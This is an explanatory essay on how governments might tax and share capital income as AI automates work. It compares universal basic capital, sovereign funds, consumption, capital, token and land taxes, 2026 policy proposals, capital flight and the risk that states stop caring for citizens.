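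The ban on selling is essential. Growiec and colleagues, who count Roemer's scheme as a forerunner of UBC, argue that UBC would stop reducing inequality if people could sell or accumulate their shares. Suppose everyone starts with one share, and the poorer half sell theirs to the richest 5 per cent, who then have 11 each. The Gini coefficient for ownership rises from 0 to about 0.73, close to the figure for American wealth today. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and let them sell the vouchers. Many sold quickly and cheaply, and managers and well-connected buyers gained control of much of industry.

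A ban on selling shares would also have to cover borrowing against future dividends, which has much the same effect as a sale. But someone who urgently needed 20,000 dollars for an operation would then be unable to raise it from their share.

Existing public funds avoid the problem by holding the assets collectively. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, although prices more than tripled between those years.

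Norway's fund is much larger, at over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars per Norwegian (Drago and Laine, *The Intelligence Curse*, 2025). It pays no dividends to individuals. Instead, the government aims to spend about 3 per cent of it a year on public services. The fund buys only foreign assets and keeps its stake in any one company small, so ministers have little chance to use it to run businesses.

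### A share or a tax

A government that wants 40 per cent of the profits of a group of companies could own 40 per cent of their shares or tax their profits at 40 per cent. In a year with profits of 100, either would bring in 40, but the two differ in other respects.

| | Public fund owns 40% | 40% tax on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Votes at company meetings, unless the shares carry none | No votes |
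| New investment | The fund pays 40% of the cost and gets 40% of the return | Private owners pay the whole cost and keep 60% of the return |
| Losses | The fund's shares lose value | Revenue falls, but the government owns nothing that can lose value |
| Repeal | The government must sell the shares, give them away or cut the dividend | Parliament lowers the rate |

Whether the public shares the cost of a machine can decide whether a company buys it. Suppose a machine costs 100 and earns 6 a year, and investors want at least 5 per cent. If the public fund owns 40 per cent of the company, private owners pay 60 and receive 3.60, which is still 6 per cent. Under a 40 per cent tax on the earnings, they pay 100 and keep 3.60, so they don't buy it. If the tax also immediately refunded 40 per cent of the machine's cost, private owners would again earn 6 per cent, and the government would in effect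 be a part-owner without votes.

This advantage applies only to shares the fund has bought. If the government takes shares without paying for them, investors may expect it to do so again and put their money elsewhere.

Growiec and colleagues expect that a tax would give capital owners more reason to hide profits and move them abroad than universal basic capital (UBC) would, though they call this speculative. UBC payments would also grow with the capital stock without any indexing rule. But UBC exposes everyone to falling markets. Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost 14 per cent in 2022, which hardly affected Norwegians because most of them live on wages, but a loss like that would hurt people who lived on their dividends.

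Alaska's experience suggests that repeal is easier than the table implies. A government can leave a fund's capital untouched and use its income for other purposes. Shares held in each person's name would be harder to take, because courts protect private property and every owner would notice.

### Taxes for an economy with less work

Rich countries raise most of their tax revenue from pay. If labour's share of income fell to 3 per cent, even a 50 per cent tax on pay would collect only 1.5 per cent of national income. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) sets out what could replace this revenue in two stages.

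Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption in the first stage, when machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the machines make. A constant tax on spending applies whether people spend wages, profits or existing wealth, and it does not penalise saving. For example, 100 invested at 10 per cent a year grows to about 195 in seven years. If a consumption tax adds 25 per cent to prices, that money buys goods worth 80 now or 156 then, so the saver can still buy 95 per cent more by waiting. If the government instead takes 25 per cent of the yearly return, the 100 grows to only 166.

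They would also tax AI services, but only when consumers buy them. A token tax on a company's use of AI would make production more expensive, as a tax on factory electricity does. A token tax on a chatbot subscription would work like an ordinary sales tax. Taxes on chips and robots would discourage companies from building them, so those taxes belong to the second stage.

In that stage, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that no person consumes, such as building more AI, and a consumption tax doesn't cover this use. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a forest, where taking more now slows growth and leaves a smaller harvest later. In their simple version, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent. If the capital is worth 1,000 and would grow by 30 per cent a year untaxed,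 a 4 per cent tax collects 40 in the first year and a 20 per cent tax collects 200, but after about 12 years the lower tax collects more each year. People who needed the money immediately would still have good reason to want the higher rate.

At both stages, Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, which is the minimum investors need in order to invest, from rents, which are anything above it. If investors would build a data centre for a 5 per cent return and it earns 25 per cent, a tax on the other 20 points does not stop them from building it. But a high return can also compensate for risk. If ten start-ups cost 10 each, nine fail and one returns 105, investors earn only 5 per cent overall, and a heavy tax on the winner would leave them with a loss.

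Korinek and Lockwood recommend setting up public funds and universal basic capital (UBC) before either stage, partly because they work as insurance. If AI makes capital owners rich, everybody shares in the gain, and if it doesn't, people still have their wages.

Ordinary economic growth would not replace these measures. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that federal debt would end up lower by 39 per cent of annual output if AI raised productivity growth in American business by half a percentage point a year for 30 years and all incomes gained in proportion. Of those 39 points, 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than the rest of the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue. If Congress kept benefits in line with incomes, most of the improvement would disappear.

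### Proposals in 2026

The most ambitious American proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends and finance housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

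Sanders values the fund at 7 trillion dollars, or about 20,000 dollars per American. If it paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get about 800 dollars annually. The fund is only about 4 per cent of American household wealth, and sharing it equally would lower the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.75 to roughly 0.71. The effect would be much larger if AI companies came to own most of the economy's capital.

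Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69 per cent favoured making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. That figure probably overstates what voters would accept after a campaign about the policy's costs, because it comes from a single question about a free gift of shares. Public ownership has supporters in both parties, since President Trump has taken government stakes in companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

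Critics argue that public ownership would create a conflict of interest. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) warns that a government with a large stake would want the companies never to fail and might hesitate to regulate them. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies themselves may welcome a public stake as protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) replies that such criticism overlooks the civic benefits of public ownership. Small stakes or non-voting shares would reduce the conflict of interest, but also the public's influence.

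In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objected that AI companies are unlike the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. This is a good point about risk, because Norway and Alaska spread their oil money over thousands of investments, whereas Sanders's fund would start with a few companies in one industry. It could diversify by selling some of its shares and buying others, but selling quickly would push down the price of the shares it sold.

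Individual share accounts already exist in the United States. Under a 2025 law, the government puts 1,000 dollars in an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028 and invests it in American shares. The accounts are nearly universal for those children, but they are not equal, because families can add up to 5,000 dollars a year. At a 7 per cent return, a child whose family adds nothing would have about 3,400 dollars at 18, and one whose family adds the maximum every year would have over 170,000. Owners can start to take money out at 18, so the shares are not protected from sale.

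AI companies have mostly talked about taxes. According to Jackson and Kanik, OpenAI suggested in 2026 that governments raise more of their revenue from capital, through higher taxes on large capital gains, company profits or lasting returns from AI. Another proposal, a token tax, would charge for the use of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would instead have governments cap the number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to everyone as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a capital tax with a basic income, but harder to evade because companies must pay before they build.

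### Which income there would be to tax

A tax works only as long as the income it falls on remains large. Growiec and colleagues compare policies by splitting income among physical capital (such as chips, data centres and robots), human thinking, and AI services (the software's contribution). Physical capital and thinking are complements because production requires both instructions and something, such as a robot, to carry them out. Human and AI thinking may be complements or substitutes.

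If AI can do all essential thinking, human thinking is no longer scarce, and neither is AI's, because copying a program costs almost nothing. Hardware then holds back growth and its owners collect nearly all the income. In a simple version of their formula, output is

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*S*),

where *K* is physical capital and *S* is all thinking. With equal amounts of each, capital gets half of all income. With ten times as much thinking as capital it gets 91 per cent, and with a hundred times as much, 99 per cent. People and AI software share the remainder.

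This determines how well each policy would work in the long run.

| Policy under full automation | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| UBC | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out equally | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits for compute and robots, paid out equally | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land, energy or consumption, paid out equally | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
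| Token tax, paid out equally | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In the short run, a token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because few people own AI companies. Later, the token tax's base shrinks as a share of income, even if people still do some essential tasks. If they do, the income goes to capital and to the people whose work remains scarce.

These results assume that better software does not make up for a shortage of hardware, that each input earns roughly what it contributes, and that people keep control of AI and its profits. The model leaves out land and energy. Growiec and colleagues also assume that capital and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion. By their formula, capital's share approaches 100 per cent only if thinking keeps growing faster than capital. If the two grew equally fast, AI services could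 keep a constant share of income, and a token tax would keep its base.

A real token tax would also cover more than software income. The price of a token includes the rent of the chips that produce it, so a tax on the full price would fall partly on compute, and that part would persist. Companies could still avoid the tax by running AI on their own machines without selling tokens, unless the law also taxed internal use.

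If the model is right, a public fund would need stakes in data centres, chip factories and robots, or in AI companies that owned them, rather than only in companies that develop software.

### If AI profits last

A lasting monopoly would change this. Suppose a data centre earns 100 when it runs a good AI model. If many companies offer equally good models, competition drives the price of using one towards zero, and the data centre's owner keeps nearly all of the 100. If only one company has a good model, it might charge the owner 40. A tax on that company's profits could then raise a great deal without discouraging investment, to the extent that the profits were rents.

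A tax on AI profits might bring in too little at first. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI than competing sellers would, so companies adopt it more slowly. The workers it can replace lose less pay, but the economy also gains less. Early in the transition, the monopolist's profits grow more slowly than those workers' losses, so the profits tax must be supplemented by a tax on the engineers and researchers whose pay is rising. Later, the profits tax alone is enough to restore the displaced workers' former living standard.

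With competition, the tax on engineers and researchers would have to fund this alone. The necessary tax rate first rises as AI becomes more productive, then falls as engineers' and researchers' pay grows. If displaced workers are to share equally in the gains, the rate has to keep rising.

### Five taxes compared

| Tax on | Base | Effect on growth | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or its income | Large, and larger as labour's share falls | Discourages saving and investment | Invest abroad, hide assets or save less |
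| Consumption | Large while people consume most output | Small if the rate stays constant | Delay spending, or make things at home |
| Inheritance | Wealth passing to heirs | Probably smaller than for a capital tax | Trusts and undeclared gifts |
| Land and natural resources | About 5% of income today | Very small | Undervalue the land |
| AI use | Sales of AI services | Discourages useful AI if businesses pay it | Use AI abroad or in-house |

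Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive global tax on capital. They admit that it would harm growth more than it would today, because growth in an automated economy depends directly on how much people save. They still prefer it because a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone, though less harmful to growth, would leave the biggest savers with nearly all the capital and the power that comes with it.

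Trammell and Patel consider large inheritances especially suitable to tax, because people seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money they will spend themselves. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. A government could tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps giving every baby a starting sum. They also suggest requiring the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, so that the wealth of the most determined savers could not outgrow everyone else's.

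Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. But a land tax cannot raise more than the land earns. With natural resources earning 5 per cent of income, taxing away all of those earnings would pay for only a small basic income. The tax could become a major source of revenue if solar farms and robot factories filled the available space.

While people still work, the best tax may depend on whose work AI replaces. Growiec and colleagues model workers' incentives and find that the government should at first subsidise AI and tax ordinary capital, because AI narrows the lead of cognitive workers over manual ones. Once manual workers are ahead, more AI would widen the gap, so in the model the government should instead tax AI and subsidise ordinary machines and manual work. A basic income does not change either conclusion.

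### Who would really pay a capital tax

Albrecht replies to Trammell and Patel that workers would bear much of a capital tax while labour still matters to production. Suppose savers insist on a 3 per cent return after tax and will spend their money if they can't get it. With a 50 per cent tax on returns, capital must earn 6 per cent before tax. Fewer machines earn that much, so companies buy fewer of them, workers have less equipment, and their pay falls. People could still save less under a worldwide tax, even though they could no longer avoid it by moving their capital abroad.

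The loss can be large. In a standard model economy where capital receives a third of income and loses 5 per cent of its value each year, the return before tax and depreciation has to rise from 8 to 11 per cent, and wages eventually fall by about 15 per cent. For each 100 of original output, workers lose 9.8 in pay while the tax raises only 7.7, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

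Albrecht argues that the problem grows as machines replace workers more easily, because companies then cut back further on capital when it becomes more expensive. If capital's share in the example were two thirds, wages would fall by 47 per cent. But Albrecht also expects AI equipment to lose about 30 per cent of its value a year, which makes the fall in wages smaller if the tax covers only returns after depreciation. The required return then rises from 33 to 36 per cent, and with capital's share at a third, wages fall by about 4 per cent.

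These are long-run results, and they assume that savers won't accept a return below 3 per cent. Rich people who already have more than they can spend might keep saving at 2 per cent. People without jobs have no wages to lose and would gain from the payments immediately. The objection therefore weakens as wages become a smaller part of income, although the tax would still slow growth. This weakening over time supports relying on consumption taxes and part-ownership first and raising capital taxes later, much as Korinek and Lockwood propose.

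### Capital flight

No country can safely set its capital tax without considering its neighbours. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but makes all new investments, including replacements for worn-out machines, in the other country. If *r* is the yearly return after depreciation and *d* is the share of value that machines lose each year, the lower-tax country has twice as much of her capital after *n* years, where

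((1 + *r*)/(1 − *d*))^*n* = 1.5.

| Return | Yearly loss of value | Years until the lower-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.3 |
| 5% | 10% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 100% | None | 0.6 |

Trammell and Patel put the first case at around a decade and the last at a year or less. They expect very high returns after full automation. But the third row shows that if equipment depreciated at Albrecht's fast rate, a government would have about a year to notice that investment was leaving, even with returns as low as today's.

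Factories now have to be near suitable workers, which limits where capital can go. Robot factories could operate in almost empty countries, in international waters or eventually in space. Tax havens are also easy to punish today because their economies are small. If a haven attracted enough robots, its economy could outgrow those of the countries trying to punish it.

Governments could reduce the problem by taxing owners instead of factories. The United States already taxes its citizens on income from anywhere in the world, so moving a factory abroad does not by itself free an American owner from tax. The owner could still hide the income or give up citizenship. M. B. Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, proposes that large companies give part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue everyone equal "supershares". A company's contribution would depend on its sales in the country,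 so it would have to give up customers there to avoid contributing.

None of this helps people in countries with few rich owners and little spending, unless richer countries agree to give away some of the revenue.

### Whether governments would still look after people

All these policies need a government that wants to share the income from capital. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would still want to once they no longer needed people's work. States funded mainly by oil depend little on taxing their citizens, and many neglect them. Drago and Laine expect AI to do the same to far more countries, an effect they call the "intelligence curse".

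In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because strikes and riots threatened production. Robots do not strike, and AI surveillance could stop protests early. AI companies could also demand a say in public spending in return for paying most of the tax. Carvalho presents this as a possible catastrophe, not as the most likely future.

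He also describes an unusual way to escape taxation. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays workers and buys food, and the state taxes each transaction. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, the state would have no transactions to tax. A tax on consumption or profits would collect nothing from such a household, but the state could still tax the value of its land, chips and robots each year, provided officials could enter the property and count them.

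The history of oil states is less discouraging than the theory. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler depended much on taxing workers, so the incentive to protect tax revenue cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think it depends on what rulers believe they must do to stay in power.

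Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They still warn against assuming that other countries could copy Norway. AGI might also make workers, soldiers and officials unnecessary, which Norway's oil industry never did.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, but this incentive would be unnecessary if machines did both. Voters also tend to consider inherited wealth less deserved than high pay. Trammell and Patel accept that people would lose the power that comes from being needed at work, but think societies could find other ways to keep power widely spread. They compare this to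 exercise, which people once got from their jobs and now get at the gym.

Their argument explains why voters might want more redistribution, while Carvalho, like Drago and Laine, explains why voters might no longer be able to get it. Both could be true if power shifts gradually. During the transition, people would still have votes and many employers would still need their labor, so that is the best time to secure a claim on capital. A fund that buys shares before automation also pays less for them than one that buys after the profits have arrived. But voters would have to agree to pay for those shares while most of them still had jobs and could reasonably doubt that they would ever need the income.
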